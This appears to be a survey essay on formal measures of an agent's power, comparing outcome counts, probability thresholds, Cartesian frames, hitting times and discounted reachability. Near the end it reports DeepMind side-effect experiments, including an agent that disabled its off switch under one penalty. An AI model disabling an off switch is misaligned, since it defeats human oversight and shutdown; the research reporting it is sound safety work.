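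Suppose that Bob may also walk away without a ball. Pulling the lever then raises his chance of getting ball 7 from zero to one in a million, so his power over getting that ball is one in a million. These differences add up to 1 over all the balls. Someone whose only choice is between ball 7 and no ball also scores 1, all of it for ball 7. This seems right, since each of them controls only whether to take a ball. By the raw count, Bob would have a million and one outcomes and the other person two.

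The measure is harder to apply when there are several actions, because "not doing it" could mean any of the others. With the overlapping buttons, buttons 1 and 4 each give A half the time. If we compare button 1 with the average of the other three, the difference for A is 0.5 − 1/6, or about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the two coin tosses. That ranks the overlapping buttons below the two coin tosses, though an agent with the overlapping buttons can do everything an agent with the two coin tosses can. We avoid this result if we compare the best and worst actions for an outcome, which gives 0.5 in both cases.

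Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, attributes to James March the view that the essence of power is the ability to restrict outcomes. The lever restricts nothing, so the random draw again scores zero. But if restricting means ruling outcomes out completely, the noisy buttons also score zero, as they did when power required a guarantee.

### Getting what one wants without trying

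Brian Barry's "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980) adds the agent's wishes to the comparison. According to Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* (2005), Barry defines an agent's luck as its chance of getting its way without trying, and its decisiveness as how much trying adds to that chance. The two add up to its chance of success if it tries. An agent has more power if it is decisive against a wider range of opposing preferences in others, so power is not the same as decisiveness in one situation. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

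Suppose an agent in one of the test cases wants A, and an agent who doesn't try presses a button at random. Luck is then 0.25 in every case. With four sure buttons, trying raises the chance of A to 1, so decisiveness is 0.75. With the random draw, trying doesn't change the chance, so decisiveness is zero. An agent with the random draw who would be happy with any of the four outcomes has luck of 1 but still decisiveness of zero.

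Luck in Barry's sense is different from the luck of Kenny's darts player. Mandelkern describes a beginner, Susie, who hits the bull once in a thousand throws. She never hits it without throwing, so in Barry's terms she has no luck and a decisiveness of 0.001. Kenny would count her hits as flukes, but Barry subtracts only the successes that would have happened anyway. Barry's approach may be enough for a measure of power, because 0.001 is close to the zero that Kenny would give her, and it increases smoothly as she improves.

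The table sets these accounts side by side, with Dahl's difference calculated from the best and worst actions.

| Case | Single outcomes guaranteed | Pairs of outcomes guaranteed | Success rate for a chosen outcome | Dahl's difference | Barry's decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Random draw | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy buttons | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
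| Two coin tosses | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Overlapping buttons | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

It is hard to decide what "without trying" means in Barry's definition. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's approach, holds that some groups are systematically lucky, meaning that because of the way society is structured, they regularly get what they want without acting. His example is capitalists, whose interests politicians protect for fear of losing elections. Lukes and Haglund reply that a single match between interests and outcomes, like a lottery win, may be luck, but that a recurring match can't be due to chance alone. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business.

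Dowding defended the idea of systematic luck again in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003). He never claimed that such luck was random, and an agent can indeed benefit reliably without having power. A prisoner who wants lunch and gets it at noon every day has no control over lunch. But Lukes and Haglund are right that an agent's normal conduct may already have effects. If we take that conduct as the baseline, we will miss some of the agent's power. We should compare it with everything else the agent could do, including stopping.

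### Ability and ableness

Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) distinguishes ability from ableness. Ability is what someone could do under suitable conditions, and ableness is what they can do in their actual conditions. Philosophers of action draw a similar line between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve but not the specific one.

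Bob presumably has the ability to choose a numbered ball, since he could do so if someone let him reach into the tub, but he lacks the ableness because the machine chooses the ball. The best attainment probability and Dahl's difference both measure ableness when we calculate them from the agent's current state, using that state's transition probabilities. To measure ability, we would have to decide which other states count as suitable conditions.

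Even Morriss didn't keep to the distinction consistently, according to *The Uses of ‘Power’* (1988), a review of his book. The review points out that he calls his numerical index an index of ableness while admitting that it includes success outside the scope of ableness.

### Requirements for a formal measure

A formal measure consistent with these arguments must give the random draw its lowest score, however many outcomes are possible. An agent whose only action leads by chance to one of a million outcomes should score the same as an agent whose only action always leads to the same outcome. A raw count of possible outcomes fails this test, while Dahl's difference and Barry's decisiveness pass it. The score should also fall gradually as an agent's control gets worse, which rules out both an all-or-nothing test of whether the agent can guarantee an outcome and a count of the distributions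 the agent can choose.

Kenny's card case shows that an agent may control a group of outcomes without controlling any single outcome in it. Every measure in the table that evaluates outcomes one at a time gives the two coin tosses and the overlapping buttons the same score. To distinguish these cases, a measure must also use groups of outcomes or whole probability distributions, as the average best reward does.

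## Counting only outcomes that can be reached with high probability

One way to keep lucky results out of the count is to choose a cut-off *p*, such as 0.9, and count an outcome only if at least one policy reaches it with probability *p* or more:

$$N_p(s) = \left|\left\{\, g : \max_{\pi} P(\text{reach } g \mid s, \pi) \ge p \,\right\}\right|$$

From the corridor, the delivery robot can reach the kitchen with probability 98.8% and the stairwell with probability 1.2%. At a cut-off of 0.9, the kitchen counts and the stairwell doesn't. In a world without chance, any cut-off above zero gives the same answer as the raw count.

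### Computing the best probability

The calculation works backwards from the target. The target itself has the value 1, and any state from which no policy can reach the target has the value 0. Everywhere else, the agent's best chance is the chance its best action offers, which is the average value of the states that action may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

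Value iteration solves this equation by repeatedly updating each state's value. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a version in which the target starts at 1, every other state starts at 0, and each round puts the current values into the right-hand side to get new ones. After *n* rounds, each state's value is the highest achievable probability of reaching the target within *n* steps.

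The robot's world has three states, the corridor, the kitchen and the stairwell. With the kitchen as the target, the kitchen has value 1, the stairwell has value 0, and the corridor has a value *V* to be calculated. In the corridor, going forward has value 0.80 + 0.19*V* and waiting has value *V*. Starting from 0, repeated updates raise *V* to 0.8, 0.952, 0.981 and 0.986, and it approaches 0.80 / 0.81.

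Starting the computation from 0 matters because the equation *V* = max(0.80 + 0.19*V*, *V*) also holds for *V* = 1, since waiting leaves the corridor's value unchanged. The true probability is the smallest solution, and an iteration that starts below it cannot overshoot it.

The computed values approach the true probabilities but never reach them exactly, so the program needs a rule for stopping. Suppose it stops when a round changes the values by less than 0.001. Suppose also that the floor is so slippery that each attempt reaches the kitchen with probability 0.0008, ends in the stairwell with probability 0.00001, and otherwise leaves the robot spinning its wheels in the corridor. The robot's best chance of reaching the kitchen is still 98.8%, because the ratio of successes to falls is the same. But the first round raises the corridor's value only to 0.0008, so the program stops and leaves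 the kitchen off the list.

Model checkers, programs that test whether a model of a system meets a stated requirement, long had this weakness. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), all of them used a best-effort stopping rule with no guarantee until a few years earlier. Quatmann and Katoen warn in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) that results can be "significantly off".

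The program can fix this by running a second iteration downwards from 1. For a robot that can only go forward, the upper values are 0.99, 0.9881 and 0.9877, and the lower values are 0.8, 0.952 and 0.981. The true probability lies between the two, so the program can stop once both are on the same side of the cut-off. If the robot can also wait, the upper value stays at 1 forever, so the program must first remove such idle loops from the model.

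### Sure, almost sure and limit-sure

Researchers in formal verification, who prove that systems behave as they should, distinguish several standards of reliability. An agent can reach a target surely if some strategy reaches it on every possible course of events, and almost surely if some strategy reaches it with probability 1.

These two standards differ if a gate blocks the stairs. On each attempt, the robot then either reaches the kitchen, with probability 0.8, or spins its wheels and can try again. If it keeps trying, it arrives with probability 1, although an endless run of failures is still possible. It therefore reaches the kitchen almost surely but not surely.

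*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) studies games in which two players move at the same moment. In one, a player throws snowballs at the left or the right window while his opponent stands behind one of them. Any fixed sequence of throws fails if the opponent stands behind the other window every time. A player who tosses a coin before each throw has a 1/2 chance of hitting her in each round, so he eventually hits her with probability 1. Randomising helps here because the opponent can anticipate a fixed plan but not a coin toss, whereas it gains nothing against pure chance.

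Their third standard is limit-sure reaching, which means that for any margin of error, however small, some strategy fails with a probability below that margin. There may still be no strategy that succeeds with probability 1. In their example, a player hides behind a hill and wants to get home, while his opponent waits with a single snowball. If he runs with probability 1% in each round, she can hit him only by throwing in the round in which he runs, so he gets home with probability at least 99%. With a smaller chance of running, he can guarantee an even higher probability. But no strategy gets him home with probability 1, because if he never runs he never gets home, and if he might run in some round, she might throw in that round.

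This gap between almost-sure and limit-sure reaching doesn't arise for an agent that faces only chance. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen point out in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* that in every finite Markov decision process, some policy that looks only at the current state attains the maximum probability. So if policies can come as close to 1 as we like, one of them reaches 1. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) proves that the gap can return when the agent must also meet a second requirement for certain. Suppose a robot may retry a sticking door that opens half the time, but must not keep trying for ever. Allowing more tries lowers its chance of failing, but that chance never reaches zero because the robot must give up at some point.

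The weakest standard requires only that the outcome be reached with a probability of at least *p*. In 1994, Hansson and Jonsson built this standard into a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic. According to Katoen's lecture slides, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, its main operator sets a threshold on the probability of a set of courses of events, and each formula is either true or false. On the original floor, with the stairs open, the robot can reach the kitchen with a probability of at least 0.95. It cannot do so almost surely or limit-surely, because no policy succeeds with a probability above 0.988.

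The cut-off *p* = 1 corresponds to the almost-sure standard, and it needs no exact probabilities. De Alfaro and colleagues note that it is enough to know whether each transition has probability 0, 1 or something in between. Baier and colleagues describe a procedure that uses only the graph. The computer removes every state that cannot reach the target, along with the transitions into it, then removes any state left without a way out, and repeats until nothing changes. On the original floor, the computer first removes the stairwell and, with it, the action "forward". The robot can then only wait in the corridor, so the computer removes the corridor too, and the kitchen fails the test. A cut-off of 1 therefore shares the raw count's main practical advantage, which any cut-off strictly between 0 and 1 lacks.

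### Choosing the cut-off from the stakes

A threshold count is easy to interpret because it lists the outcomes that someone could ask the agent for and reasonably expect to get. The agent's ability to produce these outcomes is close to the reliable ability that Mele associates with promising. Each entry comes with instructions, because a model checker that finds the highest probability of reaching an outcome also finds a policy that attains that probability.

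The user can also derive *p* from what is at stake. Suppose that relying on the agent for an outcome gains *b* if the outcome comes about and loses *c* if it doesn't. If the outcome has probability *q*, relying on the agent pays when *qb* is at least (1 − *q*)*c*, which means

$$q \ge \frac{c}{b + c}$$

For a robot that carries sandwiches, a failed delivery might be about as bad as a successful one is good, so *p* is 0.5. For a robot that carries irreplaceable blood samples, a failed delivery might be 99 times as bad as a successful one is good, so *p* is 0.99. The robot's 98.8% chance of success is high enough for sandwiches but not for the samples.

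Bulling and Jamroga make a similar point in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce* about logics of strategic ability, which usually count an agent as able to achieve an outcome only if it succeeds against the worst possible response from others. They consider this all-or-nothing standard appropriate for life-critical systems, security protocols and space missions, but not for every application.

An engineer who doesn't know the exact probabilities may still be able to apply the cut-off. Suppose each attempt reaches the kitchen with probability 0.8, but nobody knows how often the robot slides. The best attainment probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + the chance of a slide), which is at least 0.95 if the robot slides on no more than 4.2% of attempts. The engineer therefore needs to know only whether the true rate is above 4.2%. Baier and colleagues call this kind of calculation parameter synthesis, and report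 that programs have done it for models with about 100,000 states and two to four unknown quantities.

### The threshold count on the test cases

The counts for the five test cases follow directly from their best attainment probabilities.

| Case | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Random draw | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy buttons | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
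| Two coin tosses | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping buttons | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.9 excludes the outcomes of the random draw, which the raw count included, but still counts all four outcomes of the buttons that work nine times in ten. With a million balls in the tub, Ann scores a million at any cut-off, while Bob scores zero at any cut-off above one in a million.

The other two cases show a drawback of this measure. For both the overlapping buttons and the two coin tosses, the count is 4 at *p* = 0.5 and 0 at *p* = 0.51. At *p* = 0.9, both score the same as the random draw, although an agent in either case can rule out two of the four outcomes with one press.

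### What a cut-off throws away

If the noisy buttons wear slightly, so that each gives its own outcome 89 times in 100 instead of 90, the count at 0.9 falls from 4 to 0, even though the agent has lost almost nothing. In the earlier choice between a sure fifth outcome and a door with these buttons behind it, the chance that the door is the better option falls only from 0.760 to 0.756.

Deriving *p* from the stakes gives a non-arbitrary cut-off only to someone with a particular decision to make. Someone who wants to know how much power an agent has in general has no *b* and *c* to put into the formula. Averaging the count over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 avoids having to choose one. The result is the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability with which the agent can attain each one, so it belongs with the measures that add up an agent's chances of attaining each of many goals.

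A second loss is that the measure gives no credit for moderate chances, however many the agent has. Suppose an agent has a hundred buttons, each of which delivers its own prize with probability 0.85 and otherwise nothing. With a threshold of 0.9, this agent scores 0, while an agent with one sure prize and no choice scores 1. Yet if the prizes have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the hundred buttons is worth about 0.84 on average, and the sure prize is worth 0.5. Letting the agent press again would change this comparison, but then the time this takes would also matter.

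Two steps may also each meet the cut-off but fail to meet it when combined. Suppose a second corridor, exactly like the first, leads from the kitchen to an office. With a cut-off of 0.98, the kitchen counts as reachable from the start of the first corridor, and the office counts as reachable from the kitchen. The office does not count as reachable from the start of the first corridor, because the probability of getting through both corridors is 0.988 × 0.988, or about 0.976. This never happens with the raw count, or with a cut-off of 1.

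The threshold count also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Splitting one state into several can lower it, whereas the raw count can only rise. If the robot always stops at random in one of the kitchen's four corners, and we list the corners separately, each has a probability of about 25%. With a threshold of 0.9, the kitchen then adds 0 to the count instead of 1, even if nobody cares which corner the robot stops in. Counting groups of outcomes as well as single ones avoids this, because "some corner of the kitchen" still meets the threshold.

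### The passenger on a fixed tour

A passenger on a locked train that stops at ten stations visits each one with probability 1. She therefore scores ten at every cut-off, and she also meets the stricter standard of surely reaching each station. The agent with four fully reliable buttons scores only four. Yet the passenger controls nothing, and Kenny's argument that nobody brings about what will be so anyway applies to all ten stations.

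This problem doesn't show up in the test cases because only one outcome can follow each press. A single action can't give two mutually exclusive outcomes a probability above one half each, so if two of them pass a cut-off above one half, the agent must have at least two actions to choose from. But when outcomes follow one another, as stations do, one action can produce any number of them.

We could count only the places where the agent ends up. The passenger would then score 1, for the last station, while someone who may get off anywhere would score 10. Taking the logarithm turns the 1 into 0, the right score for an agent without options. But counting only end points ignores power over what happens along the way, such as a courier's power to pass through a particular town. It also gives no clear answer for a circular line, which has no last station.

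*Session 9*, a set of lecture notes on philosophical logic, describes a deliberative version of "seeing to it that", which adds the condition that the result might have failed to come true. Otherwise the circumstances made it true and the agent had no real choice. This condition rules out the passenger's stations as long as the trains are perfect. But if the train breaks down one day in a hundred, she might not arrive, and her 99% probability of arriving still passes a cut-off of 0.9, even though she has no more choice than before. The condition has to be that the agent itself could make the outcome fail.

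With probabilities, an outcome *g* then counts only if the agent can both reach it and avoid it reliably:

$$\max_{\pi} P(\text{reach } g) \ge p \quad \text{and} \quad \min_{\pi} P(\text{reach } g) \le 1 - p$$

The passenger now scores zero. So does Bob for getting a ball numbered 900,000 or lower, because he can't do anything to avoid it. Together, the two conditions imply that the probability of the outcome differs by at least 2*p* − 1 between the best and worst policies. This difference is Dahl's measure applied to the best and worst actions. It is at least 0.8 at a cut-off of 0.9, but it can be zero at 0.5, because a coin that the agent doesn't control lands heads with probability one half and so meets both conditions. The cut-off must therefore be above one half for the repair to work.

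The revised measure can still overstate an agent's power. Suppose the doors open at the first station and the passenger may get off there for good. She can now reach or avoid each of the other nine stations with certainty, so she scores nine, though she makes only one yes-or-no choice.

### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gives definitions that avoid this overcounting. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each choice open to the agent and a column for each way the environment might be. Each cell holds the resulting world, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* makes clear that a world is a whole history, not a momentary state. For a set *S* of worlds, the definitions are:

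- The agent can **ensure** *S* if some row lies entirely inside *S*.
- The agent can **prevent** *S* if some row lies entirely outside *S*.
- The agent **controls** *S* if it can do both.

In Garrabrant's example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain, which makes four possible worlds. The agent can ensure seven sets of worlds, but most of these are weak. For example, it can ensure "either I have an umbrella or it is raining" by taking the umbrella, but it can't prevent that set because it can't make the day dry. It controls only two sets, "umbrella" and "no umbrella", meaning that it can both ensure and prevent them. If it sees the weather first, it controls four, which bears on whether power depends on what an agent observes.

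Some logics of cooperation treat control in a similar way. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) describes one in which power is the ability to choose the value of a variable, so an agent with this power over a statement can make it either true or false.

The worlds are histories, so the passenger who may get off at the first station has only two, "got off" and "stayed on". She controls two sets, each containing one history. An agent with four buttons, each certain to produce a different outcome, controls 14 sets of outcomes, all except the empty set and the full set.

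These definitions have the same weakness as Brown's account of ability, because they don't allow for a small chance of failure. Garrabrant adds a third possibility to the umbrella example, a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Every set the agent can ensure now has to include the meteor and every set it can prevent has to exclude it, so the agent controls nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions one solution, which is to say that the agent has control on the assumption that no meteor strikes. Another is to restore the cut-off. If a meteor strikes one time in a million, the agent can still make "umbrella" true or false with a probability far above 0.9.

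In the table below, a group contains one, two or three of the four outcomes. The last column treats chance as the environment and requires certainty, as Garrabrant does.

| Case | Groups reachable at 0.9 | Groups reachable and avoidable at 0.9 | Groups controlled for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Random draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy buttons | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Two coin tosses | 6 | 2 | 2 |
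| Overlapping buttons | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The middle column correctly ranks the overlapping buttons above the two coin tosses. Small changes in probability also affect the score less than before. When the noisy buttons wear from 0.90 to 0.89, the agent loses control of the single outcomes and the groups of three but keeps all six pairs, so its score falls from 14 to 6 rather than to 0.

Counting sets of histories again raises the question of which differences between histories matter. If every sequence of ten presses is a separate history, the prisoner whose two buttons do nothing controls an astronomical number of sets. Garrabrant's framework allows a coarser description that merges histories, and if that description records only that the prisoner is in the cell, he controls nothing. The framework doesn't determine which description to use, so whoever measures the agent's power has to choose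 one.

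## Weighing outcomes by the time it takes to reach them

Suppose an agent has a button that produces a prize one time in a hundred. If a failed press changes nothing, the agent can press again. The chance that it still has no prize is 37% after 100 presses and 0.7% after 500, and it approaches zero with further presses, so the best attainment probability is 1. The prize takes 100 presses on average. If a failed press destroys the machine, the best attainment probability is 1%. A threshold count at 0.9 includes the prize in the first case but not in the second, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent has to wait.

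### When the agent can try again

In a finite Markov decision process, if the target remains possibly reachable from every state the agent could get into, the best attainment probability is 1. Both machines meet this condition.

To see why, suppose the agent always chooses an action that has some chance of taking it one arrow closer to the target on the graph. With *N* states, the target is never more than *N* − 1 arrows away. If *p* is the smallest transition probability above zero, the agent always has a chance of at least *p*^(*N*−1) of arriving within the next *N* − 1 steps. This lower bound may be tiny, but it never shrinks, so the probability that the agent still hasn't arrived goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

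The argument holds only if the number of states is finite. If the button's chance of working halves after each failure, from 1% to 0.5% and so on, the agent can press forever and its total chance of success stays below 2%. The state then has to include the number of failures so far, which has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many states.

The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because an agent can ignore a dead end that it knows how to avoid, such as a machine wrecked by pulling a second lever. The graph procedure for a cut-off of 1, which removes dead ends and the actions that risk them, gives the exact answer.

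In a reversible world, the agent can possibly get back to its starting point from anywhere it can go. Every possibly reachable state then meets the condition, because the agent can go back and try again after any failure. The raw count therefore equals the number of states that the agent can reach with probability 1. For example, if Bob may throw his ball back into the tub and pull the lever as often as he likes, he can get ball 7 with probability 1, just as Ann can. It is then no longer a mistake to list all million balls for both of them.

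This weakens the objection to counting, but Ann needs one turn and Bob needs a million on average. At one pull every ten seconds, that would take him about four months. The raw count is right about what Bob can get, but it leaves out how long he needs to get it.

### Expected hitting time and the diameter

The expected hitting time is the average number of steps before the agent first reaches a target state *g*. The best policy gives the smallest average:

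$$h(s) = \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[\text{steps to reach } g \mid s, \pi]$$

Each press of the prize button takes one step and leaves the agent where it was 99 times in 100, so the expected number of steps to reach the prize is *h* = 1 + 0.99*h*, which gives *h* = 100.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use this quantity to describe a whole decision process. Its diameter is the expected hitting time between the two states that are hardest to connect, when the agent uses the best policy for each pair:

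$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \mid \pi]$$

They studied how much reward a learner loses while it is still finding out how its world works. A bad action may land it in a bad part of the world, and it may need up to *D* steps to get out. Their algorithm's total loss over *T* steps grows at most in proportion to *D* and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to the square root of *T*. They also prove that for any algorithm there are worlds where it must lose at least an amount proportional to the square root of *DT*.

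The diameter of a finite process is finite exactly when every state is possibly reachable from every other, so it measures how reversible a world is. It is a flawed measure of power because it takes the maximum over all pairs of states, so one remote state can make it very large. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric point out that designers often include states that no policy can reach, such as impossible combinations of speed and position in "mountain car", a standard test problem. One such state makes the diameter infinite, so they measure it only over states that the agent can travel between.

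The diameter also doesn't measure how much control the agent has. Jaksch and colleagues distinguish processes with a finite diameter, where some policy reaches each state, from ergodic ones, where every policy does. For a passenger locked in a train on a circular line with ten stations, one minute apart, the process is ergodic and has a diameter of nine minutes. For a traveller who can change direction at any station, the diameter is five minutes. The diameters differ by only four minutes, although the passenger has no choices and the traveller can go anywhere on the line.

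### States within a time limit

A measure of an agent's position needs to start from where the agent is. Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, study an agent that has no rewards to pursue and has to learn to get around. The aim in this line of work is to learn a route to every state that the agent can reach from its starting point within *L* steps on average. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, call such states *L*-controllable:

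$$S_L = \left\{ g : \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[\text{steps from } s_0 \text{ to } g \mid \pi] \le L \right\}$$

They chose "controllable" over "reachable" because "reachable" often means no more than possibly reachable.

One of their examples has the same structure as the random draw. Suppose the first step from the start takes the agent into one of ten rooms at random, every room leads to the same hall, and the agent can return to the start from anywhere in one step. The agent always reaches the hall in two steps. Reaching a particular room takes 19 steps on average, because the agent has to return to the start and try again until it lands there. With *L* = 3, the hall is controllable and none of the rooms is, although the agent passes through a room every time it goes to the hall.

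Lim and Auer showed that a learner may need exponentially many steps to discover all the *L*-controllable states, because the route to one of them may pass through states that are not controllable. They therefore count only incrementally controllable states, which the agent can reach within *L* steps by way of other states already counted. In the example this removes the hall and leaves only the start. The smaller set contains the states that an agent new to the environment can learn to reach in a reasonable number of steps, which may be far fewer than an agent that already knew the environment could reach.

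Later work concentrates on how much exploration learning takes. An algorithm that satisfies Lim and Auer's requirement could return a route of nearly *L* steps to a neighbouring state. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead require a nearly shortest route to each state. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) gives the first lower bound on the exploration needed for Lim and Auer's problem, and an algorithm that nearly matches it.

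Counting *L*-controllable states gives lucky and skilful agents different scores, even in a reversible world. With *L* = 100, Ann scores a million and Bob, who throws balls back, scores almost nothing. But *L* imposes a sharp cutoff, just as a probability threshold does, so a state that takes 101 steps doesn't count even though one that takes 100 does.

Traps cause a worse problem. If a door opens 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise drops the agent into a pit for good, the expected time to get through it is infinite, because the average includes the runs that never arrive. A door that never opens also has an infinite expected time. A door that always opens after a billion steps has a finite one, so it appears better than the door that almost always opens. The kitchen, which the delivery robot reaches on 98.8% of trips, and the stairwell both have infinite expected times too.

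Averaging only over successful trips doesn't help. The robot leaves the corridor with probability 0.81 on each attempt, so trips that end in the kitchen and trips that end in the stairwell both take 1.23 steps on average.

Tarbouriech and colleagues avoid traps by assuming that the agent has a reset action, which returns it to the start from any state with certainty. The agent can then keep retrying until it reaches any state that is possible to reach, so the expected time to reach each of these states is finite. This assumption is reasonable in a computer simulation, but in the corridor it means that someone picks the robot up from the bottom of the stairs and repairs it in one step.

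### Discounted reachability

Discounting handles delays and traps together. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of steps the policy takes to get from *x* to *y* and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. An immediate arrival is worth 1, an arrival after ten steps at γ = 0.9 is worth 0.35, and a run that never arrives is worth 0. With γ = 1, only arrival matters, and Krakovna and colleagues show that the measure becomes the best attainment probability.

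One can also read the discount factor as a random deadline. If the world has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, then γ^*N* is the probability that it lasts *N* steps, and discounted reachability is the highest probability the agent can achieve of reaching the outcome before the world ends. The deadline is about 100 steps away on average at γ = 0.99, and about ten at γ = 0.9.

For the prize button with free retries, each press succeeds with probability 0.01, so

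$$R = \frac{0.01\gamma}{1 - 0.99\gamma}$$

The score is 0.50 at γ = 0.99, where success and the end of the world are about equally likely at each step. At γ = 0.9, the end of the world is ten times as likely as success, and the score is 0.08. If the first failure is final, the score is 0.01 at either discount factor.

The door with the pit behind it now scores 0.989 at γ = 0.99, almost the same as a door that always opens. The robot's kitchen scores 0.975 and its stairwell 0.012.

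The next table applies the measure to the test cases and shows how long the agent needs to get a chosen outcome if it can undo a press in one step and try again.

| Case | Expected steps with retries | Discounted, γ = 0.99, with retries | Discounted, γ = 0.9, with retries | Discounted, γ = 0.9, one press only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Random draw | 7 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
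| Noisy buttons | 1.22 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Two coin tosses | 3 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Overlapping buttons | 3 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

If the agent is patient and can retry, the five cases are nearly equal, and the raw count is close to right in giving each a score of four. The differences grow as the agent has less time, but the two coin tosses and the overlapping buttons still tie.

### Why discounting favours irregular arrival

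Discounting treats uncertainty about when the agent arrives differently from uncertainty about whether it arrives. Suppose one route always takes 100 steps and another is equally likely to take 1 step or 199 steps. Both take 100 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, the first route scores 0.37 and the second scores 0.56, about the same as a route that always takes 57 steps. The prize button, which also averages 100 steps, scores 0.50.

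If two routes take the same average time, the one with a fixed time can never score higher than the irregular one, because γ^*N* falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Arriving 99 steps early therefore gains more than arriving 99 steps late loses.

This is correct if the deadline is random and equally likely to fall at each step. An agent that may be shut down at any moment does better with the gamble, which has an even chance of finishing at once. But people often have a fixed deadline. If the agent has to arrive within 120 steps, the sure route always succeeds, the prize button succeeds 70% of the time, and the gamble succeeds half the time. If the limit is 50 steps, the sure route always fails and the gamble still succeeds half the time. If power means being able to promise a result by a given date, the right measure is therefore the probability of arriving by that date, and discounted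 reachability may rank the options in the wrong order.

The single score also doesn't show whether an option is poor because it may fail for good or because it is slow. At γ = 0.99, a button that can be pressed only once and works nine times in ten scores about the same as a route that always works but takes 11 steps.

### Penalising the loss of reachable states

Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, used reachability to discourage side effects. An agent that has to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to put the vase in its reward. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent makes states harder to reach than they would be in a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability averages the losses over all states:

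$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the current state and *s*′ₜ the baseline. With γ = 1, the penalty in a deterministic world applies only to changes that the agent can't undo. With a lower γ, it also applies to changes that take time to undo.

Their experiments used gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. They trained a simple learning program for 10,000 episodes under each penalty and scaled the results so that 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the behaviour to be avoided. In one gridworld, the shortest path to the goal pushed a box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path left the box movable. An older penalty, based only on how hard it was to return to the baseline, scored 0. It was at its maximum for any irreversible move, so it gave no reason to choose the less damaging one. Relative reachability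 scored close to 1.

The discount factor mattered in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carried a vase towards its destruction and the agent earned a reward for taking the vase off. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the discounted penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase was broken in that baseline, so leaving it safe on the floor put the broken-vase states a few steps further away and incurred a penalty. The undiscounted penalty avoided this behaviour because the agent could still reach those states. The discounted penalty also avoided it when the baseline was instead what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

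Relative reachability as defined above penalises losses of reachability but not gains. With the do-nothing baseline, an agent under this penalty disabled an off switch that would have ended its episode early. An agent penalised for changes in either direction left the switch alone, but that penalty also discourages useful changes.

These early results are a proof of concept and provide little evidence about the role of chance. The program estimated reachability with a shortcut that assumes a deterministic environment, so the experiments did not compare reliable with unreliable routes. The exact method requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered impractical beyond gridworlds. They also suggested weighting states, since people care about some more than others.

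If an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another, the total number of reachable states doesn't change, but relative reachability still counts the loss because it compares states one by one.

### Empowerment as time saved

Every measure so far in this section gives the passenger on a locked train a high score. If she starts at the first of her ten stations, spaced one step apart, the stations' discounted reachabilities at γ = 0.99 add up to 9.6 out of a possible 10, while the agent with four sure buttons gets 3.96. To avoid giving her a high score, a measure has to compare how long an outcome takes when the agent aims for it with how long it would take anyway, much as Dahl compared two probabilities.

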